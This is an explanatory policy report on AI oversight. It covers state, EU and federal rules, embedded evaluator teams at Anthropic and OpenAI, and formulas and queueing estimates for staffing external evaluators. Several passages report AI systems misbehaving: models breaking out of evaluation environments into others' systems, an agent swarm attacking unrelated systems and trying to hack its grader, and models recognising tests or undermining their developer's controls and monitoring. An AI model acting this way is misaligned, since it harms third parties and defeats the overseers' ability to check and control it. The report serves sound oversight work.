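# How many external evaluators are needed to oversee AI developers' own safety assessments

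## Who tests frontier AI models and who checks the tests

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI system at or near the limit of what current systems can do. A few companies build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Before release, a company's own staff test whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, break into computer networks, or escape its developer's control. The company also chooses the tests, interprets the results and writes them up. Outside evaluators in governments and private groups see some of this work, but how much depends largely on what the company has agreed to show them.

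A *developer-run assessment* is a safety test or risk analysis that an AI company carries out on its own model or practices. An *external evaluator* is a person outside the company, in government or in a private body, who checks those assessments or does separate ones. Checking ranges from document review, in which the evaluator reads the company's report and supporting records, to re-performance, in which the evaluator independently reruns all or part of the test. Re-performance takes far more hours and requires access to the model. In *delegated oversight*, the overseer leaves part of the checking to the company and supervises how the company does it.

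A *staffing ratio* is the number of overseers divided by what they oversee. It means little unless its unit is stated, because ratios that sound alike can require very different numbers of people. In a hypothetical case, six companies each release four models a year and run 25 assessments on every model, for a total of 600 assessments. "One evaluator per company" would require six people, each with 100 assessments a year and roughly two working days for each. "One evaluator per assessment" would require 600 people, a hundred times as many, if nobody handled more than one.

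Proposals often don't specify whether an "evaluator" is a person or an organisation. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a set of legislative proposals from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, would have each frontier developer engage "at least one qualified independent evaluator". This evaluator is presumably an organisation, which might assign two people or fifty to the work.

### One model from training to release

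California offers the clearest outline of the process because a state law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), requires a document at most steps. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, according to the archived copy of the statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). It places its heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

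While the model trains, staff can test early versions for dangerous abilities. By then the company must have published a frontier AI framework, a document that defines the capabilities it would treat as dangerous, the safeguards it would apply and how it decides whether to release a model. Anyone can read the framework, except for passages the company has removed to protect trade secrets or security. The test results stay within the company, and SB 53 gives outsiders no right to see them at this stage. The company also decides whether to halt the training run.

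Employees often start using a model before the public does. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that in-house versions tend to have fewer safeguards than the public product. Some comply with any request, and some may have permission to change experimental code or launch training runs. Under SB 53, the company's framework must cover the catastrophic risks of this internal use. The company must also send a summary of any assessment of those risks to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it specifies. The summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. The office does not receive the underlying test data and cannot order the company to stop using the model.

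The main round of assessments comes next, before release, and outsiders may get access to the model by agreement. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, now CAISSI) examine new models before public release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). A presidential order of 2 June set up a broader voluntary scheme, and Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised developers to allow for a government access period of up to 30 days. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reported that a previous version of the order had 90 days. The terms of the federal review were still not public in September, when the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation pressed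 for their release in its *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).

Private evaluators may also test the model at this point if the company invites them. Under SB 53, giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation does not count as deploying it, so it triggers no duty to publish. But an evaluator who finds something alarming can only report it. The company decides whether to release the model, and bills in Congress that would let the federal government block a dangerous model have not passed.

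When it releases a model, the company must publish a transparency report that summarizes its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. It may include this information in a system card, the long technical document that developers usually publish with a new model. The law allows publication "before, or concurrently with" deployment, so the public may not see the report until the model is released. After release, the company must report any critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

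### Which rules require an outside check

| Rule | Position in December 2026 | Main disclosures | Outside checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force | Framework, release report, internal-use summaries, incidents within 15 days | Not required |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Close to California's, incidents within 72 hours | Not required |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Framework (from 2028), release report, incidents within 72 hours | Yearly independent audit from 1 January 2028 |
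| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2025 | Safety framework, model report, serious incidents | Expected of companies that sign the Code, with exceptions |
| White House accord | Signed 29 September 2026, voluntary | Roadmap for safety controls by 31 December 2026 | External auditor, hired by 31 December 2026 |

California requires a developer's framework to describe its approach to using third parties for outside checks, but as the statute is worded, a developer that used none could say so. The enacted text dropped an earlier draft's requirement for yearly third-party audits of each developer's compliance with its own safety protocols. According to a California State Assembly analysis of that draft, the audits would have begun only in 2030, to give the "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow.

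Sources disagree about how much verification SB 53 provides. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a law that trusts companies to design their own risk management while empowering government bodies to verify what they claim. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's Attorney General. Kwon and Casper likewise find no independent verification mechanism. The law's text supports the critics. The state receives summaries and reviews incident reports, but it cannot demand raw results or rerun a test. The main safeguards on a company's account are a ban on materially false or misleading statements, with an exception for good faith, and penalties, which Morrison Foerster's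 *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts at no more than $1 million per violation.

New York's law is not yet in force. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The text of New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* follows California's law closely but gives the state stronger oversight powers. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the Act at the developers' expense. The office must agree to any change in the quarterly reporting schedule and can add reporting requirements by regulation. The Act also forbids a large developer to operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, but that statement covers ownership and contact details, not test results.

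Illinois has gone further than any other state by requiring large developers to retain an independent third party every year from 2028. California and New York have no such requirement, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) say the third party must audit compliance with the Act and assess the developer's internal controls. The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier-model safety, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Based on that description, an auditor could do the whole job by reviewing documents, without rerunning any dangerous-capability tests.

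In Europe, the AI Act sets developers' duties and the Code of Practice describes how signatories can meet them. Kwon and Casper explain that a developer must write a detailed model report when it places a model on the market and must reassess a high-risk model when its capabilities change materially, though the developer decides what counts as material. The Code's July 2025 text also commits signatories to having qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risk, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or the company has searched and found no suitable evaluator. A shortage of evaluators can therefore exempt a company from the requirement. The Act also allows the European Commission to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which goes further than any of the American state laws.

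The newest arrangement is the White House accord, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that President Trump signed with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Each company agrees to run internal controls on its models, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have a committee of independent directors oversee all of this. The accord creates no new regulatory requirement. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves.

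Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists the deadlines from a meeting on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold the board committee's first review. None of the deadlines requires the auditors to finish any work. The sequence is also odd, since the auditor is hired up to a month before the company has to have the minimum standards it would presumably be audited against.

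It is unclear what the auditors will do. The White House statement, which Reuters quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, says they will be hired "to monitor model safety". The accord gives the auditor a narrower task in the passage quoted by Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which is to assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". Under the narrower wording, an auditor could pass a company whose tests ran as designed but measured the wrong things. Neither version specifies how many people the auditor must send.

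### Why governments leave the testing to companies

The first reason Singer and colleagues give is that the companies hold much of the relevant technical knowledge. The people who trained a model know which tests it saw in training, where it behaves strangely, and how much effort it takes to bring out an ability that it does not show at first. A government can hire such people, but it competes for them with the companies it oversees.

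Access is even harder. A thorough check may require a version of the model without safeguards, the internal logs, or the model weights, which are the numerical parameters that make up the trained system. Anyone who steals the weights has the model. Each outsider with this kind of access adds to the risk of a leak, so companies have a legitimate reason, as well as a self-serving one, to keep the number of outsiders small.

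A 30-day window before release also gives an outside team little time to learn a new system, design tests, run them and argue about the results. In-house models may never reach a fixed version because, as Kwon and Casper observe, companies can retrain and reconnect them continuously, without the pauses that a public release imposes. A state that wanted to repeat every assessment itself would have to pay for engineers, secure premises and computing power, in effect a second safety department for each company.

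These are good reasons to delegate some of the work but weaker reasons to delegate nearly all of it, because other dangerous industries have comparable problems and more intrusive overseers. Kwon and Casper cite American nuclear plants, which have government inspectors on site, and drug companies, which must submit trial protocols to the regulator before testing begins. They also point out that an AI regulator needs information to know where to look, but only oversight could compel the company to provide it. Anthropic, which supported the state disclosure laws, says that transparency alone is no longer sufficient. Its statement carries some weight because stricter rules would burden the company.

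### When outside checking means something

Some delegation is therefore unavoidable, and it is unclear how much outside checking is enough. A workable standard is that the overseer can find a serious fault in a company's assessments, understand it, and act before it causes harm.

Mascellino recounts that in 2026 Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without authorisation after reaching the internet from evaluation environments. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed testing incidents that year. The public learned of these testing failures because the companies announced them, which SB 53 would probably not have required. Its definition of a critical safety incident covers death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophe involving more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and certain cases of a model deceiving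 its developer. A break-in that happens during a test and injures nobody seems to fall outside this definition.

Even if an external evaluator had received the logs, finding the intrusion would have taken hours of reading or a good idea of where to look. To understand it, the evaluator would have needed to know how engineers meant to seal the test environment, and to judge whether the configuration, the model's behaviour or both were at fault. To act in time, someone with the authority to stop the test would have had to step in while it was running, or at least before the next one began.

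Extra staff help with some of these tasks more than others. More readers will find more faults, up to a point. But twenty reviewers who have never built an evaluation may miss the significance of something that one reviewer who has built one would recognize. If evaluators receive the report on release day and have no power to delay the release, they cannot act before harm occurs, however many of them there are. A body with a seemingly generous staffing ratio can therefore be unable to prevent harm, so a calculation of how many evaluators to hire has to start from what they will be allowed to see and to stop.

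## Counting the assessments and the people available to check them

The yearly workload can be a few dozen items or several thousand, depending on what counts as one item. For example, before Anthropic released its model Claude Mythos 5.1, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates frontier models, assessed how well the model could do AI research. METR (2026) relied mainly on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks (standardised tests), answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also had access to the model for ten business days and ran a few tests itself. Checking 24 models a year in this way would amount to 24 items if each model counts as one, or 5,088 if each benchmark score does.

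A more practical unit is one risk area for one model, such as all the work a developer did to find out whether the model could help someone break into a computer network. An evaluator can reach a verdict on that work. A single benchmark score rarely supports a verdict by itself, and few people can judge a whole system card alone because it covers biology, computer security and other fields.

### A year's work for six developers

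A reasonable minimum is to assess each model in four risk areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend) and automated AI research. Each model a company releases therefore adds four assessments to check. Models kept inside the company need checking too. Leicht, who writes about AI policy, notes that OpenAI revealed a stronger internal model about a week after GPT-6 Astra surprised its new users.

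Other work is periodic. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports, which assess the dangers from its models and practices together, and in 2026 METR reviewed parts of the February and August reports. California's internal-use summaries, normally quarterly, add about four more items a year, and incidents add work at unpredictable times.

| Unit of work | Assumption for one developer, per year | Items per developer | Items for six developers |
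|---|---|---|---|
| Released models | 4 models, 4 risk areas each | 16 | 96 |
| Models used only internally | 2 models, 4 risk areas each | 8 | 48 |
| Company-wide risk reports | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Internal-use summaries | 4 | 4 | 24 |
| Incidents that need an investigation | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Total | | 32 | 192 |

Only the rows for risk reports and internal-use summaries are based on documents, and the risk-report row assumes that every developer reports as often as Anthropic. The other rows are planning assumptions. A firm total would require going through every system card and risk report the six companies published in 2026. With six releases and six risk areas per developer, the total rises from 192 to 336. The 96 items for released models cover the same work as the 600 tests in the earlier hypothetical case, with about six tests grouped into each item.

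Items also differ greatly in size. A quarterly summary might take a day to read. An incident can take far longer, judging by the one involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) describes a swarm of AI agents that attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading their work. Leicht complains that evaluators get only six days when developers invite them to investigate such an event.

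METR's output gives a rough idea of how much of this work outsiders now do. Between January and early November 2026, METR published at least twelve checks on developers: four reviews of risk reports or sections of them, three pre-release evaluations, two attacks on companies' internal monitoring systems, two broader assessments and one incident investigation. Eight concerned Anthropic alone, three concerned OpenAI alone, and the other was a pilot that also included Google and Meta. If each check counts as one item, METR covered about 6% of the 192. The comparison is rough because some checks went much deeper than a routine review and others examined only part of a risk area.

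### The people who could do the checking

The US government's evaluator, CAISSI, is small. It is allocated $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November. CAISSI lost one director within days of his hiring in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute is now also acting director. Other staff have left too. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the unit had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

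If each employee cost $250,000 a year, including overheads, CAISSI's $10 million budget would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing power. The number of evaluators must be lower, because an agency also needs managers, lawyers and security staff. At the same assumed cost, the British budget would pay for about 320 people.

CAISSI's workload is harder to estimate. If the unit examined 24 models a year and used the full 30-day access period for each, it would be examining two models at a time on average, and more when companies released models close together. Its whole budget would come to about $417,000 per model. Outsiders have difficulty judging its actual output because it has stopped publishing its research, and Congress began asking why in August.

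Among private evaluators, METR has the clearest headcount. It has told the press that it has about 35 employees, according to *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). Gyges guesses that only a tiny fraction of them work directly on model evaluations. METR also needs people to build tests, run its computers and raise money. It can probably afford to grow, since it raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

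| Body | Latest dated figure | Figure still needed |
|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | $10 million a year (November 2026) | Headcount, share who evaluate models |
| UK AI Security Institute | About eight times CAISSI's budget (November 2026) | Headcount, share who evaluate models |
| EU AI Office | None | Headcount, share who work on frontier models |
| METR | About 35 employees (September 2026) | Share who evaluate models |
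| Apollo Research | 6 people assigned to OpenAI (November 2026) | Total headcount |
| SecureBio | None | Headcount, size of its team for Anthropic |
| Accenture | At least $1 billion in expected investment over five years (September 2026) | Number of evaluators |
| Goodfire and Transluce | None | Size of their teams for OpenAI |

Adding up the organisations' headcounts would overstate the supply of evaluators, even if every headcount were known. A biologist at SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, can't readily replace someone who tests whether a model deceives its developer. The same few organisations also serve several companies, so a planner who counts METR once for Anthropic and again for OpenAI counts some people twice.

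On the developers' side, Gyges says only that Anthropic employs thousands of people. Many of them presumably sell the product, run data centres or do other work that safety evaluators don't need to check. The useful comparison is between evaluators and the staff who design, run and write up the company's safety assessments.

### Evaluators with desks inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every frontier company give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of outside evaluators. The team would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trains them. Amodei cited bank supervision as a precedent and committed Anthropic to the arrangement whether or not others followed.

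The consulting firm Accenture was the first partner Anthropic announced after that. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will attack models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of capacity over five years. If spread evenly, that would be at least $200 million a year from each company, about twenty times CAISSI's annual budget. Anthropic acknowledges in the announcement that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

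METR's team followed on 15 October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and workspace. Their access to internal tools and systems nearly matches that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic cannot veto publication but can require METR to redact certain sensitive information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio as an evaluator and reports early discussions with Hugging Face, among others.

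OpenAI took a more piecemeal approach. On 16 November it announced agreements with four assessors, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, for what it called the first phase of embedded assessments. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms, which give assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. Those resources can include source code, training data, monitoring systems and model checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different stages of training).

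Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, has the most fully described role. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces a team of six who will work within OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training rewards a model for undermining its developer's controls, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees say in conversation only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so.

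METR's first job at OpenAI is to look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. METR sets its own priorities within that run, and has also preliminarily agreed to test OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, by contrast produces findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. A planner should probably not count Goodfire's staff as overseers.

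Mowshowitz welcomes the four agreements but argues that they fall short of the 12 September pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to match Anthropic's employee-level access. The published terms support his argument. An employee can follow a suspicion from one project to the next, while an assessor whose access covers one training run has to request further access.

### What METR learned in eleven weeks at Anthropic

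The best-documented example of what a small team can do is METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The study ran from 12 August to 29 October, overlapping with the start of METR's October arrangement. It took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is about 28 person-weeks, or roughly 1,100 hours at 40 hours a week.

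As part of that effort, METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed benchmark scores, including some for unreleased models, along with data on training compute, headcount and AI use. It also read a private version of Anthropic's August Risk Report. But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR never asked to try the unreleased models and that Anthropic could decline individual requests. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities.

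METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. The rate was 1.9 times the earlier one on one composite of benchmark scores, but other reasonable analyses of the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

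The private Risk Report mattered because it was less confident than the public one. The public version, from August, said AI had sped up research significantly but had not doubled its pace. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, a comparison that readers of the public report could not have made.

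Readers of METR's assessment can't check much of it either. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, the company's responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material.

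Not every report is redacted so heavily. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered the risk of AI agents acting against their developers inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Competitors would probably gain more from learning how fast a company's research is moving than from learning about weaknesses in its monitoring, so evaluators may find some subjects harder to report on than others, whatever the size of the team.

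The effort behind this and other checks gives a planner something firmer than a headcount:

| Check | People and time | Person-weeks |
|---|---|---|
| METR's attack on Anthropic's internal monitoring (published March 2026) | 1 person, 3 weeks | 3 |
| METR and Redwood Research's attack on OpenAI's internal monitoring (published October 2026) | 2 people, 3 weeks | 6 |
| METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic (August to October 2026) | About 2.5 full-time people, 11 weeks | About 28 |
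| Apollo Research's four questions at OpenAI (announced November 2026) | 6 people, 4 months | About 104, if all work full-time |

Apollo's plan comes to about 26 person-weeks for each of its four questions, close to the 28 that METR spent on research speed and the related review. Two cases are too few to set a standard, but they suggest that a thorough investigation of one difficult question inside a company takes roughly half a person-year, while a narrow attack on one system can take a few weeks.

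### The dispute over team size

Having more people test the final version of a model would not solve the problems Apollo Research cites in its case for embedding evaluators in AI companies. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test of the finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model could also do damage inside the company long before release. Many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where a model runs, and no test of the model alone would reveal a gap there. Some models can also recognise a test and may behave differently during it.

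Gyges rejects almost all of this as applied to METR. Gyges argues that METR, with about 35 employees, could not check a company with thousands of employees and millions of users, or even record what that company does. Gyges also objects to METR's social and financial ties to Anthropic and calls the lack of independence the most serious problem. METR has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke, and its staff know that the company can remove them.

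Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the evaluators' work as verifying or disproving particular safety claims by the developer, so the staff required depends mainly on how many claims there are and how hard they are to test. Evaluators don't have to shadow every employee, and a model needs roughly the same safety assessments whether a million people use it or a hundred million. The comparison with thousands of employees and millions of users therefore proves less than Gyges suggests.

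Leicht has an even smaller presence in mind. A few people from an outside organisation would sit in on the company's internal discussions, examine logs and ask to speak to executives. They would also have direct contact with government agencies that could intervene. A handful of people might manage that, because their job would be to notice problems and report them, but they could not also repeat the developer's tests. Part of the disagreement over numbers is therefore about which of these jobs evaluators would do.

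The results from August to October are also evidence that a small team can achieve something. Fewer than three full-time people found and reported that Anthropic's public account was more reassuring than its private one. But METR published its review on 5 November, about three months after the Risk Report and six weeks after its own pre-release evaluation of a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. That was too late to affect decisions about the models in question.

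Gyges has a stronger case if METR has to cover the whole industry. Teams of six at each of the six companies that signed the White House accord would require 36 people, one more than METR's entire staff. METR has already promised OpenAI one assessment and provisionally agreed to a second, and companies still want pre-release checks. Leicht, who favours outside evaluators, says METR comes closest to being able to do the whole job but concedes that one organisation is not enough. Apollo itself warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if the evaluators have too few resources.

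Supporters can reply that the field is growing, pointing to METR's $71 million and to Accenture, and Leicht argues that private evaluators can hire faster than government. Gyges anticipates this reply and says that future hiring is not good enough when the situation is so serious. Money also may not buy the right people quickly. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reports. A large consulting firm can assign a hundred people to a client within months, but it is less clear that it can find a hundred who know how a frontier evaluation goes wrong.

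Hiring more evaluators would not give them more authority, and on this point the record mostly supports Gyges. Anthropic could refuse requests, dropped the check on computing power, and decided which evidence the public would see. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Leicht proposes that the government require companies to give access, so that evaluators no longer depend on an invitation. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, calls for standard access rules because METR, Apollo and CAISSI lack the time and model access that rigorous testing requires.

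Judging whether METR's six people are enough at Anthropic requires knowing how many employees produce the risk assessments they check. If 12 employees do, METR has one evaluator for every two of them and could plausibly follow most of the work. If 300 do, it has one for every fifty, and the evaluators will see mainly what they already know to ask for.

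## Calculating how many evaluators a workload needs

To find how many evaluators a body needs, divide the hours of checking it plans to do in a year by the hours one person can deliver:

evaluators = Σ (assessments × share checked × hours per check) ÷ (productive hours per evaluator × target utilisation)

The Σ means the planner calculates the first bracket for each type of check and adds the results. "Assessments" is the number of developer-run assessments that arrive in a year, and "share checked" is the fraction that gets a given type of check, such as document review or re-performance. "Hours per check" covers all of the evaluators' work on one check, from reading the developer's report to arguing about the findings and writing them up.

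Productive hours are the hours left in the working year after leave, training, travel and administration. A 40-hour week is 2,080 hours a year, of which perhaps 1,200 remain for checking. Target utilisation is the share of those 1,200 hours that the body plans to fill. It has to be below 100% because work arrives unevenly and some of it, such as responding to an incident, arrives without warning.

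The formula takes the share checked as given. The right share depends on the detection probability, which is the chance that the checks find at least one serious fault if any exist.

### A base example

Every figure in this example is an assumption. Six developers each carry out 40 assessments a year. The total of 240 is between the 192 and 336 items counted earlier. Evaluators re-perform a quarter of the assessments, at 400 hours each, and review the documents for the rest, at 40 hours each.

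The 60 re-performances take 24,000 hours and the 180 document reviews take 7,200, for a total of 31,200. One evaluator with 1,200 productive hours a year and 80% utilisation supplies 960 hours. The body therefore needs 32.5 evaluators, which rounds up to 33 people. Re-performance covers a quarter of the assessments but uses 77% of the hours.

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their base values.

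| Input | Base value | Lower value | Evaluators | Higher value | Evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessments per year | 240 | 192 | 26 | 336 | 46 |
| Share re-performed | 25% | 10% | 19 | 50% | 55 |
| Hours per re-performance | 400 | 200 | 20 | 1,100 | 77 |
| Hours per document review | 40 | 20 | 29 | 80 | 40 |
| Productive hours per evaluator | 1,200 | 1,000 | 39 | 1,400 | 28 |
| Target utilisation | 80% | 50% | 52 | 95% | 28 |

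A 10% rise in the number of assessments would add more staff than a 10% rise in any other input, because it increases both kinds of check. But a planner can probably estimate that number to within a factor of two, while the hours per re-performance are much less certain. METR's one-person attack on Anthropic's monitoring took about 120 hours and its study of research speed took about 1,100, though neither was a routine rerun of a developer's test. At 1,100 hours per re-performance, the body would need 77 evaluators instead of 33. A new body would do well to time a few re-performances before setting its headcount.

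The share re-performed matters about as much, but the overseer chooses it. Each extra percentage point adds about 0.9 of an evaluator, so the overseer needs from 10 people if it re-performs nothing to 100 if it re-performs everything. Hours per document review matter least, since doubling them adds only seven or eight people.

The total of 33 counts only trained people who are in post and doing checks, so managers and support staff must be added. The formula also treats evaluators as interchangeable. If the work needs 2.3 biologists and 4.4 computer security specialists, the body has to hire three and five, or borrow people part-time.

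### Why a fully booked team is slow

A body can have enough evaluator hours over the year and still be unable to check a model when it arrives. Queueing theory gives a rough estimate of the delay. In the simplest case, one team does checks in the order they arrive, and both the arrival times and the lengths of the checks are random. If u is the team's utilisation, the share of its time spent on checks, then the average wait before a check starts is u/(1 − u) times the average length of a check. The wait is 4 times that length at 80% utilisation and 19 times at 95%.

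The wait rises steeply because a team can clear a backlog only in its spare time. At 95% utilisation, it has a quarter of the spare time it has at 80%.

Suppose a team of five, working on nothing else, finishes an average 400-hour re-performance in two weeks. For each level of utilisation, the table shows how long a model would wait for that team and how often the check would be unfinished 30 days after the developer handed the model over, when the longest federal access period would end. The last column gives the number of evaluators the base example would need.

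| Utilisation | Average wait before the check starts | Checks unfinished after 30 days | Evaluators in the base example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 weeks | 34% | 52 |
| 80% | 8 weeks | 65% | 33 |
| 90% | 18 weeks | 81% | 29 |
| 95% | 38 weeks | 90% | 28 |

Raising utilisation from 80% to 95% saves five salaries but adds about seven months to the average wait. Even a team that is idle half the time would miss the 30-day mark on a third of its checks.

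These figures overstate the wait for a body whose teams can do each other's work. If four interchangeable teams share one queue, the average wait falls to about three-quarters of the length of a check at 80% utilisation and about 4.5 times its length at 95%. But a team of biologists can't take over a backlog in computer security, so a body of 33 specialists may behave more like several small queues than one large one. Mixing short and long checks also lengthens waits. With the base example's mix of 40-hour and 400-hour checks, the average wait in a single queue would be about a fifth longer than the simple model predicts.

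Releases that arrive together lengthen delays without changing the yearly workload. A team that does 20 checks a year, each taking exactly two weeks, is busy for 80% of a 50-week year. If a new model arrives every two and a half weeks, no model waits. But if four models arrive in the same week, the fourth waits six weeks and gets its result after eight. AI companies compete, so they may well release models close together.

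An overseer can shorten the wait for urgent checks without hiring by putting unreleased models at the front of the queue and leaving work without a deadline, such as reviews of company-wide risk reports, for quieter weeks. It might then run at 80% of capacity while checks with deadlines are rarely delayed. This works only if the less urgent work can be put off and managers don't fill the quiet weeks with something else.

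### When a missed deadline lets the model out

The length of the queue matters even more if a developer may release its model once the evaluator's time has run out. OpenAI proposed such a rule in its June 2026 blueprint for a federal law. The most capable models would have to be evaluated by CAISI (since renamed CAISSI) before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block the release, and if it missed a deadline set in law because it lacked staff, hardware or time, the developer could deploy without penalty.

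*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a provision-by-provision commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, calls this the crux of whether the proposal is sound. The rule "binds least when capacity is thinnest", because more models are released unchecked as the evaluator becomes more overloaded. If a single team ran at 80% utilisation, with two-week checks and a 30-day limit, about two-thirds of the models would be released before it finished checking them. The true share might be lower, since the team could drop a check once the model was out, which would shorten the queue for the rest.

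OpenAI's proposal partly anticipates this problem. It would make evaluations mandatory only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, and it would match new duties with staff and funding. But an agency with enough staff when the law takes effect may not have enough two years later, if developers release more models or its evaluators leave for better-paid jobs. Some deadline also has a fair argument behind it, because without one an understaffed agency could delay a harmless model for months. Khan accepts that it is legitimate to avoid putting a single government censor between a company and its release.

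Khan suggests either funding the agency according to the number of evaluations it has to do or changing what happens when it is late, for example by granting it a time-limited extension. An extension would help when several releases arrive at once, because the team could catch up in quieter weeks, but it would do little for an agency that always has more work than it can finish. Drug regulators also have deadlines, but a drug does not go on the market just because the regulator missed one.

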